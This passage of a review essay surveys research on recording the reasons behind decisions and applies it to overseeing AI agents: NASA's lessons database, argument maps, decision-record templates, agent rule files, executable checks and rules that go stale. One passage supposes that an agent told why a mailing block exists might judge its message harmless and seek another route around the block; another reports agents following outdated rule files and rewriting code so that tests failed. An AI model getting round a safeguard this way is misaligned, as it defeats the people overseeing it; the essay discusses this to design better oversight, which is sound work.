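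That change made staff turnover more damaging. NASA projects last for years and often change managers. NASA's auditors later pointed out that if the first manager didn't record what the team learned at the start, the last one is unlikely to know it. In 2009 two senior officials wrote to all the centers, urging teams to hold a workshop as soon as they finished a major piece of work, while people still remembered it. One of them, the Chief Engineer, later conceded that the letter had made no measurable difference.

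For its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database, but only six of those described it as useful. Twelve had contributed to it. Only ten knew that NASA policy required them to contribute lessons, and some of those ten admitted that they hadn't complied.

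Managers who didn't use the database said it was outdated, hard to use and full of material irrelevant to their projects. One had searched it and found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

The six satisfied managers, who said they had built lessons into their work, were 21% of those surveyed. In the 2001 survey, 17.5% had applied a lesson. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions and covered different groups, but it gives no sign that ten years of changes had helped readers much.

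More money didn't bring more lessons either. From 2008 to 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, or $2,000 per lesson. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, or $94,000 per lesson, though part of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency. Following the official procedure didn't explain the difference, since the auditors found that JPL and Glenn were the only two of the ten centers that fully complied with it.

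JPL was also the only center that contributed steadily, with 10 to 15 lessons a year from 2005 to 2010. This is probably because it ran its own internal lessons process for all its projects, and its managers concentrated on that. If they were writing mainly for colleagues at JPL, sending a copy to the national database would have taken little extra effort. That would fit Rolls-Royce's experience, where engineers kept up DRed because it helped them in their current work.

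Six of the ten centers didn't link lessons to their engineering standards. Engineers have to consult the standard anyway when they design a part, so a note there could show them the relevant lesson when they need it. Without one, they have to remember that a separate database exists and guess what to search for. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a line in the settings file, next to the sandbox exemption, with the reason for it or where to find that reason.

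The Chief Engineer defended the database, which cost about $750,000 a year, by citing monthly usage figures. The NASA Office of Inspector General remained skeptical, with good reason. According to GAO's 2002 report, the office then in charge counted visits and searches but not how often anyone applied a lesson, so a manager who searched five times and found nothing would still add five to the count.

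A lesson differs somewhat from the rationale for a decision because it is general advice to other projects. Several managers ignored the database because they considered their own projects unique, but someone who inherits an exemption can't dismiss the reason for it as irrelevant. She also knows which setting she is asking about, which makes searching easier. Successors in AI oversight may therefore look for reasons more often, and find them more easily, than NASA's managers did with lessons. But outdated entries and unrecorded failures could be just as much of a problem.

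### Which explanation the evidence favors

Researchers could also ask practitioners what they would use recorded reasons for, but they have seldom done so. Burge (2008), in *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty*, points out that after more than 30 years of research, few studies had examined what practitioners need, and many rationale projects had received little or no empirical evaluation. In a pilot survey, Burge asked software developers how they would use rationale and what they saw as the main barriers. The sample was small, so the survey is better for suggesting uses to test than for ranking them. People are also poor judges of what they would do with a tool they don't have. At NASA, 12 of 28 managers didn't use a database that was available to them and that they were officially encouraged to use.

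Low demand is the weakest of the three explanations. Herbsleb and Kuwana's 6% comes from people who were still making the decisions, but in every study where outsiders had to understand a finished design, they asked about reasons. People may also seem indifferent because they reasonably gave up after one or two failed searches. Ten of the sixteen managers who used NASA's database got nothing from it.

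People can want other people's reasons without wanting to write down their own. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught about a dozen software designers to use QOC and contacted them again eight months later. None of the seven who replied had used it or expected to, yet most of their work was on new versions of existing software, so they constantly dealt with past decisions. The small size of many ADR collections is therefore weak evidence about demand from readers.

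The evidence suggests that missing content is a bigger problem than poor access. The designers Karsenty studied had the documents in front of them and still had many unanswered questions. Garcia and colleagues found that reasons were missing from documents that people were already consulting. NASA improved the search in its database, but most of the managers who used the database afterward didn't find it useful. Access still matters. More than a quarter of NASA's managers had never heard of the database in 2001, and even in 2012 managers complained that it was hard to find anything relevant. But if missing content is the larger problem, AI search will help less than its supporters hope.

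This is a judgment from a few studies, most of them small and decades old, and none of them about people who oversee AI agents. A company with many agents could run a better test. Suppose that it has several hundred settings whose makers have moved on, each with a decision record. Researchers would divide the settings at random into three groups:

1. The record stays where it is, in a shared folder.
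2. The same record opens from a link beside the setting.
3. The link opens an improved record, for which a researcher has interviewed the original decision-maker about premises and rejected options.

The researchers would count only the occasions when a newcomer changes, renews or questions a setting, since that is when the reasons matter. Suppose each group has 40 such occasions. If newcomers open the record 5 times in the first group and 30 times in the second, poor access was keeping them away. If they open it only 6 times in the second group, they don't want it even when it is one click away. To test the records' content, the researchers would compare how often readers in the second and third groups still have to ask a colleague. If that happens 20 times in the second group and 8 times in the third, the original records left out what people needed.

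The researchers should collect most of this from logs, without asking people each time whether they wanted the reason. Engineers who had a helpful examiner in the warm-up relied on the examiner more afterward, so reminding people that answers exist could create the demand the study is meant to measure.

At the end, the researchers would ask the newcomers who never opened a record why they thought the setting was there, and compare their answers with the reasons the original decision-makers gave. If nearly all of them had guessed correctly, the company could safely keep fewer records. If a quarter were wrong, as in Kuffner and Ullman's study, some of them would have changed safeguards based on a false assumption.

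## Which formats are read and used again?

A new analyst who opens the right record may still miss the reason for a decision, because it is deep in a long document or because the writer had no heading to put it under. Researchers have tried giving records more structure, making them shorter, displaying them where people work, and turning written rules into programs that enforce them. Most tests lasted a few hours or less, so they can show that people understand a format but not that a busy successor will open the record years later.

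### Argument maps and ordinary reports

Engineers at Rolls-Royce adopted DRed, the argument-map editor, largely because it helped them while they worked. In *Evaluation of How DRed Design Rationale Is Interpreted*, Aurisicchio, Gourtovaia and colleagues (2007) tested whether it also helps later readers. They redrew four engineering reports as DRed maps containing the same information. Eleven graduate trainees, randomly divided into groups of five and six, answered one question about each report. The groups swapped formats after every question.

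| Question | Points in a full answer | Faster format | More complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which issues did the designers address in the fairing, a streamlined cover? | 13 | DRed | DRed, by 40% |
| How did they deal with carbon formation? | 4 | DRed | No clear difference |
| What problems arose in welding the sealing strips? | 3 | DRed | No clear difference |
| Why did they choose a three-piece part over a two-piece one? | 2 | Ordinary report, slightly | No clear difference |

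The maps helped most when readers had to collect many points from across a document, so they would suit a newcomer who wants to know everything a team considered before launching an agent. They gave no clear benefit on the fourth question, which is about why the designers rejected an option and is closer to what successors usually need.

Even the 40% may be partly due to luck. After the researchers excluded three very poor answers, the group that began with DRed gave more complete answers on average to all four questions, including the two it answered from ordinary reports. The researchers suggest that reading a map first taught people how to read the reports, but this group may just have had better readers, which could easily happen with groups of five and six. The researchers also scored the answers for correctness but didn't publish the results, because they needed more research to interpret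 them. The map readers may therefore have found more of the right points but also added more wrong ones.

Other features of the experiment worked against DRed. The trainees had learned the program two weeks earlier and hadn't used it since. Some didn't know how to search it, and some had trouble moving from one chart to the next. The researcher who drew the maps wasn't an experienced user either. With practiced readers and better maps, DRed's advantage might have been larger.

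In *Special Issue*, a 2008 journal editorial, Burge and Bracewell write that a later article by the same team shows DRed improved both answers and time. Bracewell wrote DRed and took part in the research, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence than this summary.

A map can also help by prompting the writer to record more. Aurisicchio, Bracewell and Wallace (2006), in *Evaluation of DRed a way of capturing and structuring engineering processes*, compared four DRed folders with four older reports. The folders averaged 2 possible answers per issue, against 1.5 in the reports, and 2 arguments per answer, against 1. A successor would therefore have more rejected options to learn from. However, the researchers had picked the DRed folders for their detail and accuracy. Designers had also filled in the folders during the work but written the reports afterward, so the timing may explain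 as much of the difference as the format. Even with a map, one of the seven designers in the wider study wrote entries so short that the researchers often couldn't understand them.

### What a fixed structure leaves out

*Development and experimental testing of a collaborative design rationale method* (le Poole, Duchateau and colleagues, 2023) measured the burden of recording reasons in a structured format. In the experiment, at Delft University of Technology, 30 students and ship-design professionals worked in teams of three. Each team had to fit seven rooms, such as a galley and a medical room, into two compartments of a ship. They did this twice with different layouts, once with a tool for recording reasons and once without.

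Each entry in the tool recorded whether two rooms should be close together or far apart, and why. For example, the waste store should be away from the cabins for hygiene. The tool then drew an arrow between the two rooms on the layout. Recording reasons took about 26% of the session. Even so, 82% of those who answered a questionnaire thought the gains outweighed the drawbacks, and most said the tool gave them a better overview of the problem.

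The researchers scored the layouts made with the tool no higher than those made without it, and the sample was too small for statistically significant results. More importantly for handovers, people were reading reasons they had written themselves half an hour earlier. The experiment supports the idea that recording reasons can help a team while it works, as at Rolls-Royce, but it didn't test whether anyone else could reuse them.

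The fixed structure made entries easy for people and software to read, but it limited what the teams could record. One team moved the emergency generator to another deck because the rooms didn't fit, which was arguably its most important decision. Its members pointed out that the tool couldn't record the move because every entry had to link two rooms. An oversight form could have the same fault. If every entry has to name an agent and the safeguard it is exempt from, the team can't record that it considered monitoring a new kind of agent and decided not to.

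### Short and long decision records

A plain-text record is more flexible, but someone has to choose its headings. In *One Size Fits All?*, Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026) compared templates for architecture decision records. Two of the researchers first scored five templates and kept the best two, Michael Nygard's short template and MADR (Markdown Architectural Decision Records). MADR also has fields for the options considered and the arguments for and against each.

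Thirty-three software engineering undergraduates then each wrote two records a week apart, one with each template. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Nygard's template had a median of about 0.8 and MADR about 0.7, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

Nogueira and colleagues also report a probability of superiority of 0.82, which means that a student's score was higher with Nygard's template about 82% of the time. Cliff's delta, the share of comparisons that one side wins minus the share it loses, was 0.64, which the researchers classify as a large effect. Both figures match 27 students scoring higher with Nygard's template and 6 with MADR, since 27 ÷ 33 is 0.82 and (27 − 6) ÷ 33 is 0.64. They measure how consistently students scored higher with the short template, not how much higher they scored.

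What it won at was mostly being convenient to write. The score had three parts:

- Comprehension counted for 15%. It measured whether students could find the template's sections for the context, the decision and the consequences.
- Usability counted for 50%. It combined the time a student took, how often they consulted the instructions and how objective they found the template.
- Ease of adoption counted for 35%. Students rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the template.

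Nobody read a record written by someone else, so "comprehension" here means recognizing the parts of a form. MADR also earned no points for its sections on rejected options, which are its main advantage for a successor. Several students commented that MADR explained the reasons for a decision more fully. They preferred Nygard's template for everyday work and small projects, and MADR for large projects or when there was more time.

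The result still matters, because people will write fewer records if they find the template tedious. A team could keep Nygard's headings and add one line for rejected options.

A little evidence comes from working teams. Nogueira and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Ahmeti and colleagues introduced decision records to developers at a company and surveyed them before and after. The developers reported being more satisfied with their documentation practices and relying less on individual memory. Ahmeti and colleagues didn't specify which template the company used.

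### Reasons shown beside the work

A good record may go unread if it is stored away from where people work, as NASA found with its lessons database. SEURAT, a research tool from the mid-2000s, displays reasons inside the program where people write code. It marks a file's icon when somebody has recorded reasons for that file. When a programmer points at a bookmark next to a piece of code, the tool shows which recorded decision that code implements.

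In *Rationale-Based Support for Software Maintenance*, Burge and Brown tested SEURAT on 20 graduate students and software professionals. The participants had to make three changes to a five-year-old program for booking conference rooms: correct a fault, improve the program internally without changing what users saw, and add a feature for users. One group had SEURAT and the recorded reasons, while the other had only the ordinary programming software.

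On average, the SEURAT group found the right code and finished the task faster, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The tool helped people with less expertise more than it helped experts. That is encouraging for handovers, since even a skilled newcomer starts out knowing little about the particular system. Burge and Brown mainly measured speed rather than the quality of the changes, because they had kept the tasks simple.

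The experiment has often been the best evidence available on showing reasons beside the work, but it can't isolate the effect of placement because the comparison group had no recorded reasons, rather than the same reasons in a separate folder. SEURAT also warned its users about inconsistencies in the reasoning, which may have helped them. Having reasons doesn't always make a clear difference, either. Burge and Brown cite an experiment by Bratthall and colleagues in which people with access to the reasons changed one system faster and more correctly, but the results for a second system were inconclusive.

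The Delft participants gave placement some support. When asked which functions had been most useful, they mentioned the arrows and room sizes drawn on the layout most often by far. But one team said it would rather see arrows on request than all at once. The picture was already crowded with seven rooms, and a settings file for a hundred agents could be much more crowded. A short link beside each setting would avoid most of the clutter, and the full reason could appear only beside the few settings where a mistaken change would do serious harm.

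### From written rules to executable checks

Developers give AI agents standing instructions in a rule file, a text file such as AGENTS.md that the agent loads before it starts work. More than 60,000 public software projects have one. If putting instructions where the agent will load them were enough, agents would reliably follow these files.

Researchers disagree about how much rule files help AI agents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reviews several studies. Lulla and colleagues found that agents with a rule file finished sooner and processed less text. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such files didn't consistently help agents complete tasks but raised costs by more than 20%. Zhang and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions were the only individual rules that improved performance, and that randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had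 selected.

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) proposes turning the rules into programs. For example, the rule file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids agents from using the command "npm run compile". ContextCov has a language model convert that rule into a check that blocks the command and displays the rule when an agent tries it. Other checks look for forbidden patterns in code or for files in the wrong place. Some rules are too vague for this kind of check, such as one requiring a component to have a "proper API", or interface, through which others can change it. For these, a language model judges the agent's work and can only issue a warning.

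Sharma tested this on 300 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. All the agents had the rule file. Some had nothing else, some also received criticism from a second language model, and others also received the results of the checks. The agents that received criticism or check results had up to five rounds to correct their work.

| What the agent had | Final changes that broke no rule | Tasks solved |
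|---|---|---|
| Rule file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rule file and criticism from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rule file and executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks raised compliance by 21 percentage points, and the agents solved slightly more tasks. The result for criticism is a reason for caution about having one AI remind another of the rules.

However, Sharma used the same checks to correct the agents and to grade them, so the 88.3% measures how often agents ended up passing the checks, which isn't quite the same as how often they did what a project's developers wanted. People who examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code judged 82.8% to be genuine. Sharma also had a language model compile the rule files from existing documentation and settings, rather than having the projects' developers write them.

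A smaller study provides some evidence that doesn't depend on ContextCov's own grading. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed agents' past mistakes in copies of a personal repository, with and without the fixes. Without a check, agents again forgot to update a count in the documentation, and the check caught this mistake in every run. A written rule about estimating task time didn't change an older model's habit of overestimating. The study had only three runs per condition, all in one person's repository, but the contrast between the check and the written rule agrees with Sharma's results.

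### The reason missing from the block

When ContextCov blocks "npm run compile", its message includes the rule's text and an instruction to check the output of a background program instead, but not the reason for the rule. Sharma explains in the paper that VS Code compiles changes continuously in the background, so the forbidden command may trigger an unnecessary full recompilation. The stored check includes the rule's original wording and the heading it came from, so a successor can trace the rule back to the file. But the check has no field for why the rule exists, and the rule file doesn't explain it either.

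Suppose the background program breaks one afternoon and a developer wants to run the command just once. If they know the reason for the block, they can see that the likely harm is a few wasted minutes. Otherwise, they can't tell this block from one that protects customer data, because both messages look the same. They may obey a rule that serves no purpose that day, or get into the habit of overriding blocks and eventually override the wrong one.

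Sharma argues that even a mistaken block is useful because it makes a developer either correct the agent or clarify the rule. ContextCov is deliberately strict for this reason. It treats "Use pnpm" as a project-wide ban on three other tools for installing software packages, unless somebody writes down an exception. But a developer can't choose well between the two responses without knowing what the rule was for.

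Ship designers have had this problem for much longer. Le Poole and colleagues write that many shipping rules come without their reasons. Their example is a rule that ships carry twice the lifeboat capacity they need, divided between the two sides. The implied reason is that if the ship tips to one side, the boats on the other can still hold everyone. A designer who knows only the required number can check whether an unusual arrangement of boats complies with the rule, but needs the reason to judge whether it is safe.

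A partial remedy is to put the reason in the message. For the team that requires approval for large mailings, it might look like this:

```
BLOCKED: A person must approve messages to more than 50 customers.
Reason: An agent emailed 400 customers about a sale that had ended.
Rejected: A limit on emails per day, which would not have stopped it.
Full record: decisions/customer-messages
```

Whoever writes the check usually knows the reason at the time, so the extra lines take little effort to write. But an agent that reads the reason might conclude that its own message is harmless because the current sale is still on, and look for another way to send it. The check has to cover every route the agent could use, since the explanation may not persuade it. Nobody appears to have tested whether explanations like this help agents or successors.

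### Understood in a test, used at work

The table below separates reading in a test from reuse at work, because a format could do well in a test but never be opened at work. Reuse means that someone other than the writer later relied on the record. "Measured" means that researchers counted, timed or observed the result, and "reported" means that users described it.

| Format | Cost to write | Evidence of reading in a test | Evidence of reuse at work | Main failure |
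|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument map (DRed) | Reported: reduces the need for written reports | Measured: faster on three of four questions, more complete on one | Unknown | Measured: some readers had trouble moving between charts |
| Reasons linked to pairs of rooms (Delft) | Measured: 26% of the session | Reported: better overview of the problem | Unknown | Reported: no way to record a decision about a single room |
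| Short decision record (Nygard) | Measured: only within a combined score, which favored it | Unknown | Reported: developers at one company relied less on memory, template unspecified | Unknown: may omit rejected options |
| Longer decision record (MADR) | Measured: only within the same combined score, which was lower | Unknown | Reported: same study, template unspecified | Reported: slow to fill in and cluttered |
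| Reasons beside the code (SEURAT) | Unknown: the participants didn't write them | Measured: faster on average, but not significantly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rule file | Unknown | Measured: agents broke no rule in 67.0% of tasks | Unknown | Measured: agents broke at least one rule in 33.0% of tasks |
| Executable check | Unknown | Measured: agents broke no rule in 88.3% of tasks, which shows compliance and not understanding | Unknown | Measured: about one reported violation in six was false, and sample messages gave no reason |

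Lore, the proposal for labeled commit messages, would have "unknown" in every column.

Because there is so little evidence about reuse, it makes sense to choose a format by how much work it takes to write and how much harm a wrong decision would do. A dismissed alert probably warrants one line beside the setting, including the rejected option, while a hotly disputed launch can justify a map. A limit that an agent must never cross needs a check, because a third of the agents' final changes in Sharma's experiment broke a written rule they had been given. The reason for the check should be recorded with it, for whoever later has to decide whether to remove it.

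## How to tell when a recorded reason has expired

Suppose a new analyst finds a rule that two agents must never write to the customer database at the same time. The recorded reason is clear. Agents corrupted a table that way two years ago. Since then, the company has replaced both the database and the AI model that runs the agents. The analyst has to decide whether to trust the old reason.

### Deference and distrust

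The argument for deferring to an existing rule is that it can prevent harm even after everyone has forgotten how it does so. The writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road, and argued that the reformer should find out why it is there before removing it. A lack of incidents doesn't show that a rule is useless, because the rule may have prevented them.

Two instructions can also prevent the same failure. Chakrabarti (2026) points out in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* that removing either one then looks harmless, but removing both brings the failure back. Someone who didn't know the reasons for the instructions would have to test every combination to be sure which ones were safe to remove. The median rule file in the study has 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations.

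The argument for distrusting a rule kept out of caution is that it may protect against nothing. In an example from Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), an agent running on the model Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so engineers added resets that cleared the text. The next model they tried, Opus 4.5, didn't have this habit, and the resets had become "dead weight". *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that an outdated check is worse than none, because it still passes work without testing what people think it tests.

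Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask whether the old decision was a restriction or an exemption. Keeping a restriction after its reason has expired usually wastes time, but keeping an exemption that long leaves a danger in place. Deferring to the old decision on credentials.txt isn't cautious, because it leaves an alert off. A sensible default is therefore to keep a restriction until someone shows that it's unnecessary, and to end an exemption unless someone shows that it's still justified. There are exceptions, such as a restriction that stops an agent from installing urgent security updates.

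### How rule files grow

Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of rule files in 1,867 GitHub repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its lifetime. Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions were removed in a rewrite, a single change that removed at least three-quarters of a file. The files then grew back. The 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first rewrite grew by 2.8% per change before it and 4.8% after.

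Maintainers tend to keep each rule when they consider it individually, then discard most of the rules at once when they rewrite the file. These rewrites seem to do some harm. In a comparison of 11 cases from real repositories, AI judges found that agents satisfied 42.1% of the relevant requirements with the old file and 37.5% with the rewritten one.

Older instructions were also less likely to be deleted. If maintainers were removing instructions as they went out of date, the chance of deletion should rise with age. Chakrabarti attributes the pattern to maintainers forgetting why an instruction is there and becoming afraid to touch it. In support, people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Alternatively, bad instructions may disappear early, leaving the good ones to grow old. Chakrabarti tested a version of this explanation and it fitted the data poorly,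 but this kind of evidence can't settle the cause.

Only 0.9% of the instructions came with a recorded reason. To test whether reasons help, Chakrabarti had AI maintainers build up instructions for writing tasks over 51 rounds of feedback, without seeing the full requirements. Maintainers who left no reasons for their successors ended with lists 211% longer than a reference list. Those who recorded why they added each instruction and what happened next ended with lists 1.4% longer. But recording reasons did not help the maintainers satisfy more of the requirements, as both groups satisfied about 44%, compared with 86% for the reference list.

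In the real repositories, an AI given reasons reconstructed from each project's history deleted 17.1% of a file, and agents using the result satisfied 44.2% of the requirements. Without reasons, the AI deleted 6.0% and agents satisfied 37.6%. The test was small, but it suggests that recording reasons helps people who distrust old rules as well as those who defer to them. Chakrabarti still advises keeping a person involved in deletions and never automating the deletion of safety-relevant instructions.

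### Six weeks of failures in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept an unusually detailed history of what happens to rules after people add them. It comes from a repository that holds the researcher's own job search, language study and household administration, which three AI agent tools edit every day under shared rules. The study covers the six weeks from 4 September to 15 October 2026, and its ledger lists 118 agent failures, the fix for each and whether the failure came back.

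Stale documentation was the largest class, with 48 failures, followed by agents stating wrong facts, with 20. That lead depends largely on two full audits on 14 October, which produced 35 of the 48. Without that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures. Those 13 were persistent, though, because each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check for one kind of stale statement, another kind appeared within nine days. For example, references to scripts that no longer existed appeared after the check on item counts was added.

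The repository also has a monthly audit in which an AI looks for stale statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the audit on 47 real stale statements, which later corrections had identified, and 20 planted ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the real ones, finding about half in an average run and 64% in three runs combined. Three models, run three times each, together missed 12 of the 47. In every run, at least 93% of the findings were correct.

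The audits were good at spotting contradictions between files. They found every planted error in a schedule, because another file gave the correct time, but only a third of the planted errors in descriptions of what a script does. This is a serious limit for oversight decisions, because if a company shuts down the license server that one agent depends on, no file about the agent's exemption will contradict any other. The test may also overstate how well the audits work, since an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 real statements.

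Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures, including the forgotten count and the inflated time estimates. The table shows how often each occurred with Sonnet 5.5.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an old count in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 2 runs |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
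| Using a forbidden long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that wiped unsaved notes | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Only the replay about the reversed decision supports the conclusion that a fix is no longer needed, though three of these fixes might appear unnecessary. In the cover-letter replay, a written ban on long dashes remained in force throughout. In the replay about unsaved notes, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the block had nothing to stop. The time-estimate replay failed because of another rule, which told the agent to put off optional work when a deadline was near.

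Some of the failures may occur only in older models. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 used the long dash in 2 of 12 drafts, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. Sonnet 4.5 also overestimated task times in two of three runs, with or without the rule.

The owner of the single repository wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and settled disagreements about how to classify them. With three runs per condition, a mistake that an agent makes in one run out of five has a 51% chance of not appearing. Three runs may be enough to decide whether to drop a rule about punctuation, but not one about deleting data. More runs would be affordable, since all 30 with Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

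### Agents that follow outdated information

An organization's agents may not notice when a reason no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 invented situations in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is out of date. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

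Gemini's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. When both remarks were about the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini was right 92% of the time if the researchers asked directly whether the old information still held, but only 30% of the time if the question took the old information for granted. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%. A successor who asks "Since credentials.txt holds only dummy passwords, can I switch off the other alerts too?" is taking the old information for granted, which worked worst. "Does credentials.txt still hold only dummy passwords?" is a much better question. Newer models may do better on both kinds of question.

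An agent can notice a conflict between two sources and still follow the outdated one. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small programs whose rule files required one coding convention while the existing code used another. When the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI added features to these programs, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the program's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

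Xu and Wu attribute this to training. Developers train models to rank instructions above anything the models read while working, so that a malicious web page can't redirect them. A rule file counts as an instruction, so it outranks the code. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

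That sentence is an instruction to distrust old rules, and it worked because the file was the outdated source in every test. Elsewhere it could be dangerous. If a rule file forbids storing customer addresses in logs and one module stores them by mistake, an agent that follows existing code may copy the mistake. The sentence suits descriptions of how the code looks, such as which logging tool it uses, but not rules about what an agent may do. Its other half, an instruction to report every inconsistency, is the useful part for oversight. Both agents given it reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

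### How long a set of premises lasts

A rationale usually depends on several premises, so it becomes unreliable much faster than any one of them. Suppose a team lets an agent run outside the sandbox because it needs the license server, can't reach that server from inside, handles no customer data, and can't change other systems. If each premise independently has a 15% chance of failing in any year, the chance that at least one fails within a year is about 48%.

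The probability that a single premise still holds after three years is then 0.85³, or about 61%. The probability that all four still hold is 0.85¹², or about 14%. The chance that at least one has failed passes 50% after about 13 months.

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) derives a general version for premises that fail at different rates. The probability that they all still hold is at most e^(−*t* × *S*), where *t* is the time since the decision and *S* is the sum of the premises' failure rates. A 15% chance of failing each year corresponds to a rate of about 0.163, so four premises over three years give e^(−1.95), which is again 14%. Every extra premise increases *S* and so lowers this limit, even if nobody wrote the premise down.

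Premises often fail together, which changes the chance that all of them last. If all four always failed at the same moment, their chance of lasting three years would be 61%, the same as for a single premise. In a more realistic case, there might be a 10% chance each year of a move to a new cloud provider, which would make all four false, and a 5.6% chance of each premise failing separately. Each premise still has a total yearly risk of 15%, but the chance that all four last three years is now about 37%. That chance could fall below 14% if premises tended to fail at different times, though shared causes seem more common. A shared cause also makes monitoring easier, since someone who watches for the move to a new provider is watching all four premises.

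Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, propose rating a decision only as highly as its weakest premise. This is better than averaging, which lets three strong premises offset a weak one. But if four independent premises each have a 61% chance of still being true, the decision is rated 61% even though the chance that all four are still true is about 14%, so the rating is best treated as an upper limit on that chance.

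The 15% is only an illustration, and real rates could be very different. Gilda and Gilda audited two of their own projects and found that 20–25% of design decisions had stale evidence within two months. At a constant rate, about three-quarters or more would have stale evidence within a year, though two projects are too few to establish a general rate. When a premise fails, someone should review the decision, but it isn't necessarily wrong, because the team may have other good reasons for it.

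### Finding premises that nobody named

People can't check whether a premise still holds if they haven't identified it. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, tested whether AI can find premises in architecture decision records. They use "premise" more narrowly, to mean an earlier decision that, if reversed, would force a team to review a later one. For example, the team behind a British government publishing tool decided to store every revision of a document in the tool's own database. That choice depends on an earlier decision, missing from the later record, to have such a database.

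The researchers collected 1,060 records from 36 projects and chose 60 decisions to study. Two AI models labeled each decision's premises, meaning the earlier decisions it depended on. They agreed on 61 premises. For 58 of those, they also agreed on whether the record mentioned the premise, and 16 of the 58 were not mentioned. Other models then tried to find the premises. Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the models in the original plan, found 85% of them, and 68% of its suggestions were correct. A simple word-matching program found 44%, and 49% of its suggestions were correct. It found only 2 of the 16 unmentioned premises.

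That is accurate enough for a tool that suggests what to review when a team reverses a decision, provided a person checks the suggestions. But the labels came from two models made by the same company, and a person independently checked only 32 of the premises, and only for whether they were stated or unmentioned. The method also can't find premises that aren't decisions in the collection, such as "the file holds only dummy passwords". An AI could propose those from logs, but it might invent some.

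The researchers also looked for decisions that were still in force after a team had replaced one of their premises. They examined 66 replaced decisions and found only two or three such cases. Perhaps teams usually notice, or perhaps few later decisions depend on the ones that teams replace. The search was incomplete because the researchers looked for unmentioned links in only 30 of the 66 cases and left out decisions made after the replacement. This is still the best evidence that decay is less common than the calculation above might suggest, at least for premises that are themselves recorded decisions.

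### Dates, events and new models

An expiry condition is a stated event or date that obliges someone to reconsider a decision. A date is the simplest kind. Gilda and Gilda propose attaching a date to every piece of evidence. When that date arrives, the team would have to check the evidence again, record a reason for continuing without it, or retire the decision. Reviewing by date can catch a failure that nobody foresaw, but only late. With yearly reviews, a premise that fails at a random time stays false for six months on average before anyone checks it. Teams under pressure also put reviews off, which is why Gilda and Gilda want automatic alerts. Alerts don't ensure careful reviews, though, and an analyst with 40 renewals due in one afternoon will probably approve them all.

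An event tied to a premise can bring the decision back to someone's attention as soon as it matters, but news of the event may not mention the decision. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, an assistant picks a restaurant for the evening, and a later notice about a power cut at a substation doesn't name the restaurant or its district. Similarly, an email about retiring an old server may not mention the agent that depends on it.

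Merimi and colleagues had an AI record three to eight "watch conditions" describing events that would upset the plan each time it made a decision. They then matched incoming notices against 128 invented decisions, half of which should have changed.

| What the system compared with each notice | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and its stated evidence | 62% | 17 |
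| The same, with all the background facts | 100% | 89 |
| The same, with watch conditions instead | 92% | 20 |

Watch conditions caught nearly all the important news without producing many irrelevant alerts. However, these decisions lasted three days at most, and the researchers supplied the relevant background facts. An oversight decision may depend on something that nobody thinks of for years. Two weaker models also overreacted by abandoning every plan for which the related disruption had ended before the plan began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of those plans. An expiry condition should therefore trigger a review of the decision rather than an automatic reversal.

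Re-testing when the model changes works for rules that exist because of an agent's behavior. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and a date to test it again. The team would then replay the original failure in an isolated copy without the rule. Re-testing does not help with premises unrelated to the model, such as the existence of a license server.

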